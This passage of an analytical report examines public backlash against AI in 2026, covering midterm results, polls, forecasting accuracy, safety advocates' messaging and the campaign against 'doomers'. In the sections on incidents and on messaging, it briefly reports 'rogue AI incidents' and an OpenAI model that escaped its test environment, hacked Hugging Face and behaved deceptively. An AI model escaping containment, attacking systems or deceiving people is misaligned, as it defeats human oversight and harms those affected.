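Many commentators read the results as a verdict on AI. In *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, Chow (2026) credits anger about data centres with helping Democrats to win Congress. Newsweek, which had rated every member of Congress on AI policy, reported in *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost by the next day were "boosters." That figure means little without the share of boosters among the Republicans who won. If most House Republicans were boosters, most of the losers would be too, whatever voters thought about AI. Newsweek also lists President Trump's approval, living costs and corruption among the campaign's main issues.

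A comparison with the cryptocurrency industry also suggests caution. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White 2026) shows that the main crypto network's candidates won all 74 races in which they were clear or likely favourites, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. About half of the network's $154.5 million went to candidates who lost. It failed in Ohio's Senate race even though the industry spent $64 million there. The crypto and AI industries were both unpopular and spent in similar ways, often backing Republicans in a bad year for the party. Either industry's money might have done better in a different year.

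### Jobs, incidents and daily use

Nobody seems to have repeated the 1999 beer and yoghurt experiment with AI by showing people a company's real claims and then measuring whether they want more restrictions. The experiment with videos about self-driving cars and finance came closest, but it measured how credible people found the speakers, not their support for laws. The case for or against the companies therefore depends on surveys and timing.

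Worry about jobs is the public concern that best matches AI developers' claims. McClain and Park report that 71% of Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024, while only 5% expect more jobs. The share expecting fewer jobs rose most among adults under 30, from 61% to 73%, and their overall concern about AI rose too. They are also the most likely to want the entry-level office jobs that Amodei said might disappear.

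The theory has two problems. People aged 50 to 64 are almost as likely to expect job losses (72%), yet they have become less concerned about AI. Perhaps they expect the losses to fall on younger people, but the survey did not include that question. The fear also predates the companies' claims. In 2017, 72% of Americans told Pew that they worried about a future in which robots and computers could do many human jobs. The companies may have added a date and their own authority to a fear that already existed.

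General worries about money are also linked to anxiety about AI. Navigator found that 49% of people who were uneasy about their own finances or the national economy were more anxious than hopeful about AI, compared with 29% of those who felt confident.

Incidents are a strong explanation for the events of autumn 2026. Hashim and Irwin blame Leading the Future's troubles above all on a series of "rogue AI incidents" in the preceding months and the backlash that followed. This fits Navigator's figures, in which the share of people who wanted Congress to focus on AI rose by four points in the eight months to August and by ten in the next two. The companies had been making large claims for years, so the claims cannot easily explain such a sudden rise. However, the election campaign peaked in the same two months and may have contributed. Incidents also cannot explain why opposition to data centres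 had grown so much by July.

Past claims may have made the incidents more damaging, as they did for nuclear power. But the claims about nuclear power were reassurances, whereas leading AI companies had said publicly that their technology might kill everyone. When a model misbehaves, these companies can fairly say that they warned people, but people can then ask why they built it despite the danger.

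Using AI has not made people defend the industry. In Navigator's poll, 62% of frequent users wanted more regulation, although they were more hopeful than anxious about AI, by 40% to 26%. People who rarely or never used AI were more anxious, by 58% to 11%. Some of that difference must arise because people who dislike AI avoid it. Most adults under 30 use chatbots, but they are as likely to say chatbots hurt their creativity as help it.

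Patients defended insulin and IVF because a ban would have taken away something they needed. ChatGPT users lose nothing if their town votes against a data centre, because one elsewhere can process their requests. AI companies have many users, but so far few of those users have had a reason to defend the companies.

### Broken promises or believable ones

Critics often accuse AI companies of hype. If the critics are right, the companies risk the loss of trust that Batteux and colleagues found with vaccines, where people trusted a confident speaker less once the claim had failed. Benjamin Todd, a writer who has long argued that advanced AI might come soon, gives reason to doubt the accusation in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), which compares forecasts with 18 months of results.

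Almost everyone underestimated how quickly AI's abilities and revenue would grow. Todd had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but models reached 94% by September. Superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events, expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined yearly revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it reached $100 billion by July. Only company leaders were too optimistic, and only slightly. Developments they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

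A second scoring, Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, finds that the median forecast in a survey for 2025 was mostly close. For FrontierMath, the median forecast was 40% and the result was 40.7%. Forecasters clearly underestimated progress on only one test, Cybench, where they were 20 points too low. So the largest surprises were in longer-range forecasts, and the case that everybody was too cautious is weaker for forecasts one year ahead. Neither scoring suggests that the companies had invented the progress.

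Promises about what AI will be able to do are easier to check than promises about how it will change people's lives. Nobody can yet say, for example, whether AI will fit a century of progress in biology into a decade. Todd also notes that AI has not yet had large effects on economic output or employment, as most forecasters expected, so the 71% who foresee fewer jobs are responding mainly to a prediction. Pew earlier found that 64% of the public expected fewer jobs, compared with only 39% of AI experts. The public seems to have accepted the boldest version of the companies' claim about work.

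AI's promoters therefore have a different problem from the campaigners for Proposition 71, whose cures did not arrive when voters expected them. People appear to believe that AI companies can do much of what they say, and many would prefer that the companies not do it. More accurate forecasts would not help, and better products might make the problem worse by making the forecasts more convincing.

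People will have to wait for the benefits of AI that they welcome. In Navigator's poll, half of Americans chose health and science as one of the two things about AI that made them most hopeful. If AI takes jobs before it cures diseases, the companies could face anger first over the job losses they predicted and then over the delay in the cures they promised.

### The industry's complaint about warnings

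Some leaders in the industry blame pessimists. In January 2026 Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, said that respected people had done a lot of damage by telling stories about the end of the world. In October 2025 David Sacks, an investor then advising President Trump on AI, accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering" to win regulations that suited it, and said it was mainly responsible for the rush of state AI laws.

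The timing gives the complaint some support. Concern rose fastest between the end of 2022 and the summer of 2023, when warnings of extinction first reached the front pages. Safety and security was also the most common worry on Navigator's list, chosen by 44% as one of their top two. But that category covers cyberattacks, scams and weapons as well as threats to humanity. Concern also levelled off after 2023, although the warnings continued. Advocates outside the companies have run their own campaigns, and researchers have tested some of their messages.

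Critics of the industry reply that the industry itself frightened people. Tangermann, in *The AI Industry Has Fumbled Its Public Image* (2026), argues that the companies had an attractive story about freeing people from drudgery and spoiled it with "fearmongering and out-of-touch outbursts." Huang and Tangermann agree more than they seem to, because some of the most widely reported warnings came from people selling AI. Amodei's statement that AI may eliminate half of entry-level office jobs is both a warning to workers and a description of what the product can do. Even if the companies had not mentioned the danger, their promotion would have revealed it, because they can't promise investors a machine that does most human work without workers hearing the promise too.

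There is also a moral reply to Huang, which is that if the warnings are true, the public is entitled to hear them, even if they lead to stricter laws. The warnings could be bad for business and still be true.

Distrust of the speaker may matter more than the tone of the message. Navigator asked respondents to pick up to three bodies they would most trust to regulate AI, and 48% chose independent experts while only 21% chose AI companies. Even a company that asks for rules can be distrusted. Anthropic helps to fund Public First, the network that wants stronger safeguards, and anyone who shares Sacks's suspicion will see that money as a bid for regulations that suit Anthropic.

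## AI safety advocates: warnings, credibility and counter-reaction

Unlike the companies that warn about AI, most campaigners for AI safety have no AI to sell. Many of them want the restrictions that companies fear, such as compulsory testing, a pause in training larger models or an international ban on superintelligence, so they may count a public backlash against AI as success. But a backlash against their own movement would harm their cause, because they need scientists to join them, officials to listen and both parties to vote for their laws.

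Even a backlash against AI may not give safety advocates what they want. A town that rejects a data centre does not affect what companies train elsewhere, and a ban on chatbots for children would not restrict research on superintelligence.

Warnings can also backfire in three ways. They can attract investment by advertising AI's power. They can damage advocates' credibility if a predicted date passes without incident or a claim proves too strong. And they can provoke organised opposition or tie AI safety to one political party.

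### Warnings as advertising

Some critics of the industry regard talk of extinction as marketing. *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* (Wennerberg, 2026) reports that the technology critic Paris Marx has called it a "science fictional storyline" that hypes the companies' products and plays down more ordinary harms. *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (Ball, 2026) calls it a story that the AI industry has imposed.

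*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical analysis, offers a simpler explanation for the recent boom, suggesting that ChatGPT attracted the investment and that the investment then led to more warnings. This fits the order of events, since the first famous open letter came four months after ChatGPT.

The critics have a better case for earlier years, when few investors took seriously the idea of artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that can do most of what people can. In 2010 DeepMind's founders met Peter Thiel, who became an early investor, through a conference that Eliezer Yudkowsky had helped start. Yudkowsky was already warning that AI might destroy humanity. Elon Musk and Sam Altman helped found OpenAI in 2015 partly because they feared what Google might do with AI. In 2023 Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than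 anyone else." Altman was teasing an opponent, but these events partly support his claim.

Warnings about AI probably attracted money and talent to the field when it was small and its goal sounded absurd. By 2026 investors could see how much OpenAI and Anthropic were earning, and had little need of Yudkowsky's warnings to convince them that AI might be powerful.

### Dates and certainty

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, describes how superintelligent AI might soon kill almost everyone. By November 2025, Kokotajlo put the main breakthrough at around 2030, with a lot of uncertainty. In November 2026, Wennerberg recounts, the same group expected AI to match a laboratory's own researchers sometime in 2027. The forecasters were right to revise their estimates as evidence came in, but people who remember only the title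 may think the forecasters were wrong, and then that they made it up.

The vaccine experiment by Batteux and colleagues suggests that advocates who give a range of dates would lose less trust than those who name a single year if events turn out differently. So far, though, AI's abilities have grown faster than most forecasters expected, so warnings about capability have held up fairly well. Predictions of catastrophe are harder to judge, because nobody can confirm them in advance and a year without a catastrophe is weak evidence against a danger that depends on machines nobody has built yet.

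Warnings can also lose credibility when they are offhand or heavily qualified, because listeners may reasonably doubt that the speaker means them. Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on making AI systems do what people intend, wrote in September 2026 that he put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Wennerberg thought he said it as casually as a fun fact about the office. Buck Shlegeris, another safety researcher, gave a 20% chance that within a year AI would leave his readers dead, enslaved or caught up in a disaster, in the middle of a long and heavily qualified post.

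### Principles, letters and a book

The Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with catastrophic risks from technology, organised several of the best-known public efforts.

| Date | Effort | What it asked for | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2017 | Asilomar AI principles | Voluntary commitment to 23 principles | Thousands signed, and California's legislature endorsed them in 2018 |
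| March 2023 | Pause letter | Six months without training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | More than 30,000 people signed, but no leading company paused |
| May 2023 | Extinction statement, by the Center for AI Safety | Treat extinction from AI as a global priority | 28 countries signed a declaration at Bletchley Park in November |
| September 2025 | *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares | An international halt to work on superintelligence | The book became a bestseller. No government agreed to a halt |
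| October 2025 | Statement on Superintelligence | A ban until scientists broadly agree it is safe and the public supports it | More than 100,000 people signed, including prominent figures from both American parties |

The institute named the 2017 conference after the biologists' 1975 meeting at Asilomar and held it in the same place. Blue and Hogan (2024), in *Getting democracy wrong*, argue that the 1975 meeting was a poor model because attendance was by invitation and the people who build a technology should not define the public debate about it. They also describe a meeting at Asilomar 25 years after the original, where participants concluded that the approach no longer worked. The fight over GM food had shown them that scientists' assurances would not settle commercial and ethical objections, and many geneticists now had money at stake.

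No leading AI company complied with the pause letter, whereas everyone complied with the biologists' moratorium of 1974. The biologists were asking colleagues to stop work that few of them could yet sell. The letter's signatories were asking competing companies to stop, and the most famous signatory, Elon Musk, was setting up his own AI company.

The pause was more popular with the public. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) cites YouGov polls from 2023 in which about 60% of respondents supported it and 43% were at least somewhat concerned that AI might end humanity. The paper also argues that experts' warnings led to rapid political action, including the Bletchley meeting and an international network of AI safety institutes.

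There is good evidence that the extinction statement influenced political leaders. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, quoted it in her annual address to the European Parliament in September 2023, and the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, quoted it in October, shortly before hosting the meeting at Bletchley. They might have acted anyway because of ChatGPT, but the statement clearly helped to define the problem for them. It had the unusual advantage of being signed by two of the most respected researchers in the field, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as the heads of the leading companies.

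Those company heads also made people suspicious. Critics pointed out that executives who signed the warnings could have paused their own work, and the computer scientist Joanna Bryson called the extinction statement "openly regulatory interference," according to *Measuring the Machine* (2026). Others objected that the letters ignored the harm AI was already doing. A *Nature* editorial, which *Big bang, low bar* disputes, told people to stop talking about a future doomsday when AI posed risks in the present.

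Academic critics later attacked the 2025 book as well. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, questions each step of its argument that an explosion of machine intelligence would lead to human extinction. The 2025 book's title gives no date, which makes its prediction hard to prove wrong. But the title also leaves no room for doubt, so readers who think the chance of disaster is 10% may find the book hard to endorse even if they support the same treaty.

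Yudkowsky and Soares have tried to avoid looking like enemies of technology. In *Are you anti-technology?*, on the book's website, they say that they publicly champion nuclear energy and cryonics, and that they would let informed customers risk their own lives on almost any invention. They argue that superintelligence is different because its builders would be risking everyone's lives.

### The resignation of September 2026

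Campaigners tried many ways to reach a larger audience in 2026. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026) describes an event in Berkeley where people who usually made videos about romance novels or climate change learned how to talk about rogue AI. The documentary *The AI Doc* brought several of the most pessimistic researchers to cinema audiences. Weiss-Blatt, a longtime critic of what she calls AI panic, complained that the film made them seem more reasonable than they are.

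Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on September 8 had more effect than any of this. He left after three years and posted that AI laboratories were gambling with people's lives. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reported two days later that 100 million people had seen the posts. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right and that the company did not yet have a plan.

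*Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) cites polling by Blue Rose Research suggesting that AI rose further among the public's concerns in one week than in the previous year. Amodei published an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier," and Altman and Musk also endorsed finding ways to slow the most advanced work. Many lawmakers called for regulation.

The sudden increase is decent evidence that the resignation mattered, because a gradual worry about jobs or electricity would not have jumped that week. The rogue AI incidents of that summer may also have contributed, since they gave people a reason to believe Coxon. He also had advantages that campaigners can't easily copy. He had worked inside the company and was giving up his job there, so nobody could say he was advertising its product.

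### Do extinction warnings distract from present harms?

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Hoes and Gilardi tested the complaint that *Nature* and others had made in 2023. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, most of them in the United States and 1,500 in Britain. One group read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity. Other groups read about AI's present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated AI's capabilities, how likely various outcomes were and how much they would matter.

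Headlines about extinction made people rate AI as more capable of causing catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They had a less consistent effect on people's views of present harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses.

| Change in ratings of present harms after extinction headlines | First experiment | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause them (scale of 1 to 5) | +0.18 | Not reported | +0.12 |
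| They are likely within ten years (1 to 10) | Not reported | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Their impact would be large (1 to 10) | Not reported | −0.42 | +0.11 |

If hearing about extinction distracted people from other risks, their concern about those risks would fall. The only such fall just missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing multiple hypotheses, and it disappeared in the third and largest experiment. The only change that remained significant after the correction was the rise of 0.18. So people who hear about extinction seem to keep worrying about other risks.

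This is good evidence about readers, but the critics were also worried about institutions. A government has limited staff and research money, and it could devote them to superintelligence even if the public stays just as worried about bias. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the experiments leave open who sets the agenda and who gets the money. The participants also answered right after reading a few headlines, whereas the public has heard these warnings for years.

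The experiments were less encouraging for people who want to campaign on extinction. In every group in the third experiment, participants thought that AI was less capable of causing a catastrophe than of causing present harms, and that a catastrophe was less likely.

### Which messages move people

Researchers who want stronger regulation have since looked for better messages. In October 2025, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans (*From Catastrophic to Concrete*, 2025). Each participant saw 15 sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set. In March 2026, Social Change Lab, a British group that studies protest movements, ran a randomised trial with 3,467 British adults. It measured how willing participants were to act after each had read about one kind of harm. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026), a forum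 post by a technology entrepreneur, reports the trial's scores.

| Subject of the message | American test | British trial, score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | Not tested | 100 |
| Jobs | First of six themes | 58 |
| Children | Second | Not tested |
| Relationships | Not tested | 38 |
| Extinction | Last | 14 |

Two tests with different methods in different countries ranked extinction last, so the finding is probably sound. But in the American test, even people who found all 18 messages convincing had to call some of them the least compelling, so a message could finish last and still persuade people better than no message would. The test had no control group that read no message. Such a group mattered in the 1999 experiment on GM food, where every message did worse than no message.

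Trippenbach and colleagues offer three reasons for the poor result. People avoid thinking about death, they underestimate how fast something grows when it keeps doubling, and they pay little attention to dangers unlike anything in their own lives. The first reason doesn't fit the test very well, because messages about weapons of mass destruction are also about death, and they beat messages about extinction. The third seems more likely, since people have nothing familiar to compare extinction with.

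*Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (Engagious, 2026) supports this. Groups of liberal and conservative Americans turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened to a script. In July, the script argued that people should worry about catastrophe because Musk, Altman and Amodei had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In August, Engagious replaced these warnings with an account of an OpenAI model that had escaped from its test environment, hacked the AI company Hugging Face and behaved deceptively. Few participants had heard of this, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that the new script had a large persuasive effect on both groups.

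The comparison is far from a clean experiment, because each focus group had different people, the firm published no scores, and it had also changed other parts of the script. Still, the result fits the public reaction in September, when incidents and an insider's resignation had more effect than years of statements by chief executives. It also shows why a company's warning can be a poor tool for advocates, since people who distrust the company need some other reason to believe the warning. Fight for the Future, a group that campaigns against AI surveillance, responded to the executives that month with a statement called *Don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026).

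Engagious also found that participants supported all six policies it proposed, such as mandatory incident reporting, whether or not they feared a catastrophe. Advocates may therefore not need to persuade people that AI could cause extinction to get such laws. Conservatives disliked "more regulation" in general but accepted particular rules. When the firm tested a script promoting AI, many participants did not believe the script's promises about health, food and economic growth.

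Fear seems to work better for some demands than for others. In *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?*, an Oxford master's student reports an experiment with 1,200 Americans. Fear and a credible message made the risk seem greater, but explaining that regulation would work seemed to do even more to win support for it.

### The dispute over a mass movement

Effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited money, funds much AI safety work. Some of its members worry about turning AI safety into a mass movement. They point to Muehlhauser's hypothesis that cryonics and molecular nanotechnology suffered because their advocates sought publicity before doing much science. If this worry is justified, campaigners could annoy the AI researchers whose help they most need.

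Supporters of a mass movement reply that AI safety is no longer in that position. The leading companies employ teams of safety researchers, and governments have institutes that test models. Hoes and Gilardi cite a survey in which the median machine learning researcher gave a 5% chance that human-level AI would lead to an outcome such as extinction. A survey of cryobiologists in 1982 would not have found comparable support for cryonics.

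I find the reply convincing about 2026, and the field's earlier history goes further and counts against the hypothesis itself.

Yudkowsky was writing for a general audience in the 2000s, and Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* was a popular success in 2014, before most of the technical work on modern systems. Cryonics and Drexler's grey goo also got publicity first, but many leading AI researchers later came to share the advocates' concerns, probably because AI systems began to work. Nobody has built a molecular assembler or revived a frozen patient, so chemists and cryobiologists never had the same reason to reconsider.

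It is less clear that a mass movement would demand the right things. Protests about extinction have not drawn large crowds. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports that PauseAI, the largest international group campaigning on extinction, drew about 300 people to its biggest protest so far, in London in February 2026. More than 1,800 people signed a petition against one data centre in a small Pennsylvania town. Signing a petition takes less effort than attending a protest, so the comparison exaggerates the difference, but Wennerberg saw the same gap at a book event, where the audience laughed at a question about why the two groups of protesters had so little in common.

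Trippenbach and colleagues want to recruit people through their worries about jobs and children, and think the resulting pressure will help win laws against larger risks too. Wilson also favours a mass movement but is more hopeful about appealing to the larger risks directly, and cites a 2023 survey to argue that Americans would be receptive. The British campaign group ControlAI approached politicians instead of the public. With a staff of three, it persuaded more than a hundred members of parliament to publicly support AI safety measures by warning of human extinction.

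Choosing a message because it tests well also puts advocates' credibility at risk. Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher who opposes most of these restrictions, says in *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public* that he respects people who sincerely fear extinction, but objects to organisations that survey the public to find whatever will turn people against AI. Advocates can answer that most of them do care about jobs and children. But a campaigner who mainly fears extinction and talks only about electricity bills gives opponents a fair reason to call the campaign dishonest.

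Ng adds that fear spread by oil companies held back nuclear power and led to millions of deaths from air pollution. The history of American reactors points mostly to other causes. His broader point, that restricting a useful technology can lead to deaths, does not depend on who spread the fear.

### Miller's case for moral stigma

In 2023 the psychologist Geoffrey Miller proposed a much harsher kind of backlash. He argued that AGI forecasters focus on how hard AGI is to build and assume that talent and money will keep arriving, but that both might stop if the public came to see AI research as evil.

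Miller expected job losses, sexual uses of AI and violence committed with AI to provoke this stigma, and thought decades of science fiction had prepared people for it. Friends, partners and landlords would avoid AI researchers, who had little practice at being disliked and could mostly move to other well-paid computing jobs. Investors and suppliers would leave for fear of being tainted. Laws restricting AI would become easier to pass, as laws against chemical weapons and human cloning did once people found these repugnant. Miller thought stigma could slow AI more than formal regulation would, and he rejected violence as almost always counterproductive.

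One objection is that shame works best on people with a conscience. The first to resign may be those who worry most about safety, leaving the work to colleagues who worry less. Miller could reply that losing staff would still slow a laboratory down, but many people would have to leave.

Stigma also spreads to related work that did not provoke it. In Darwin's account, cryobiologists who wanted no association with cryonics also suppressed papers on cooling dogs. If the public came to despise AI researchers, it would probably also despise those working on safety or medical diagnosis.

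Worry about AI would also have to spread across borders, and South Koreans, for example, are much less worried than Americans. Even within one country, opposition from a large minority may not be enough. California voted to fund embryonic stem cell research when many Americans thought it was morally wrong.

Violence is also a risk, whatever Miller intended. In November 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices after an alleged threat from someone who had been involved with the protest group Stop AI. The group said it was committed to nonviolence.

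So far, Miller's description of the public's anger has proved more accurate than his prediction of its effects. Voters have restricted data centres, but AI companies have continued to raise large sums, and nobody has shown that they are short of researchers.

### The campaign against "doomers"

People who want faster AI development have used moral stigma themselves. "Doomer" became a common insult for AI safety advocates in 2023, especially among effective accelerationists, a loose online movement that wants technology to advance as fast as possible. That October the investor Marc Andreessen wrote that if someone holds AI back, the deaths it could have prevented are "a form of murder".

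The label can mean someone who is nearly certain of extinction, someone who thinks even a 5% chance of it is too high, or someone who wants companies to report accidents. Critics with no ties to the industry sometimes distinguish between these views. For example, Steven Pinker's essay *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026) separates AI safety from AI doom.

The campaign grew much larger after Coxon resigned. Johnston collected more than 10,000 posts from dozens of accounts and sorted them into nine lines of attack, including that effective altruism is a "doomer cult" and that AI safety belongs to the "woke left." All nine lines of attack spiked just after the resignation. Many of the busiest accounts had ties to the White House, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz or political groups funded by the industry, such as Leading the Future.

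Johnston is a critic of the industry, and he searched for accounts that were already pushing these arguments, so one cannot tell from his figures how much of the hostility came from people with money at stake. Some of the accounts he found had no known ties to AI companies, including a few on the left that dismiss safety fears as hype. He also concedes that well-funded groups are spreading the opposite message. But the timing shows that a successful warning can provoke a counter-campaign within days.

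President Trump joined in on September 14, spending the day calling AI risk a hoax and asking why AI bosses would ever want to be regulated, according to Stan's *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears* (2026). The White House shared a Pentagon post asking for "Americanism, not effective altruism." In *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, Scribner (2026) had to explain what effective altruism was, which suggests that most voters didn't already have an opinion of it.

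These attacks have not visibly changed what Republican voters want. In June 2026, before the attacks, the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) found that majorities in both parties supported compulsory safety standards and that 86% of likely voters wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. In October, a month after the president's posts, most Republicans still told Navigator they wanted more regulation. Because the two polls asked different questions, they could have missed a modest fall in support, but Republicans clearly had not turned against regulation as a whole. No experiment seems to have tested whether calling someone a doomer makes people trust that person less.

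Politicians may be more easily influenced than voters. The Republican platform of July 2024 promised to repeal President Biden's order on AI, saying the order imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas." The order required developers to share safety test results with the government. Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, more than a year and a half before the "hoax" posts, so the campaign of September 2026 did not cause the repeal. The platform suggests that some Republicans already saw AI safety as a Democratic cause, although Trump was also revoking many of Biden's other orders.

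That association is probably a greater danger to advocates than the insult. After 2004, federal policy on embryonic stem cells depended largely on which party held the White House, even though the research had supporters in both. AI safety still has support among Republican voters, and some Republicans have signed statements in favor of it, but keeping that support may depend on who delivers the next warning.
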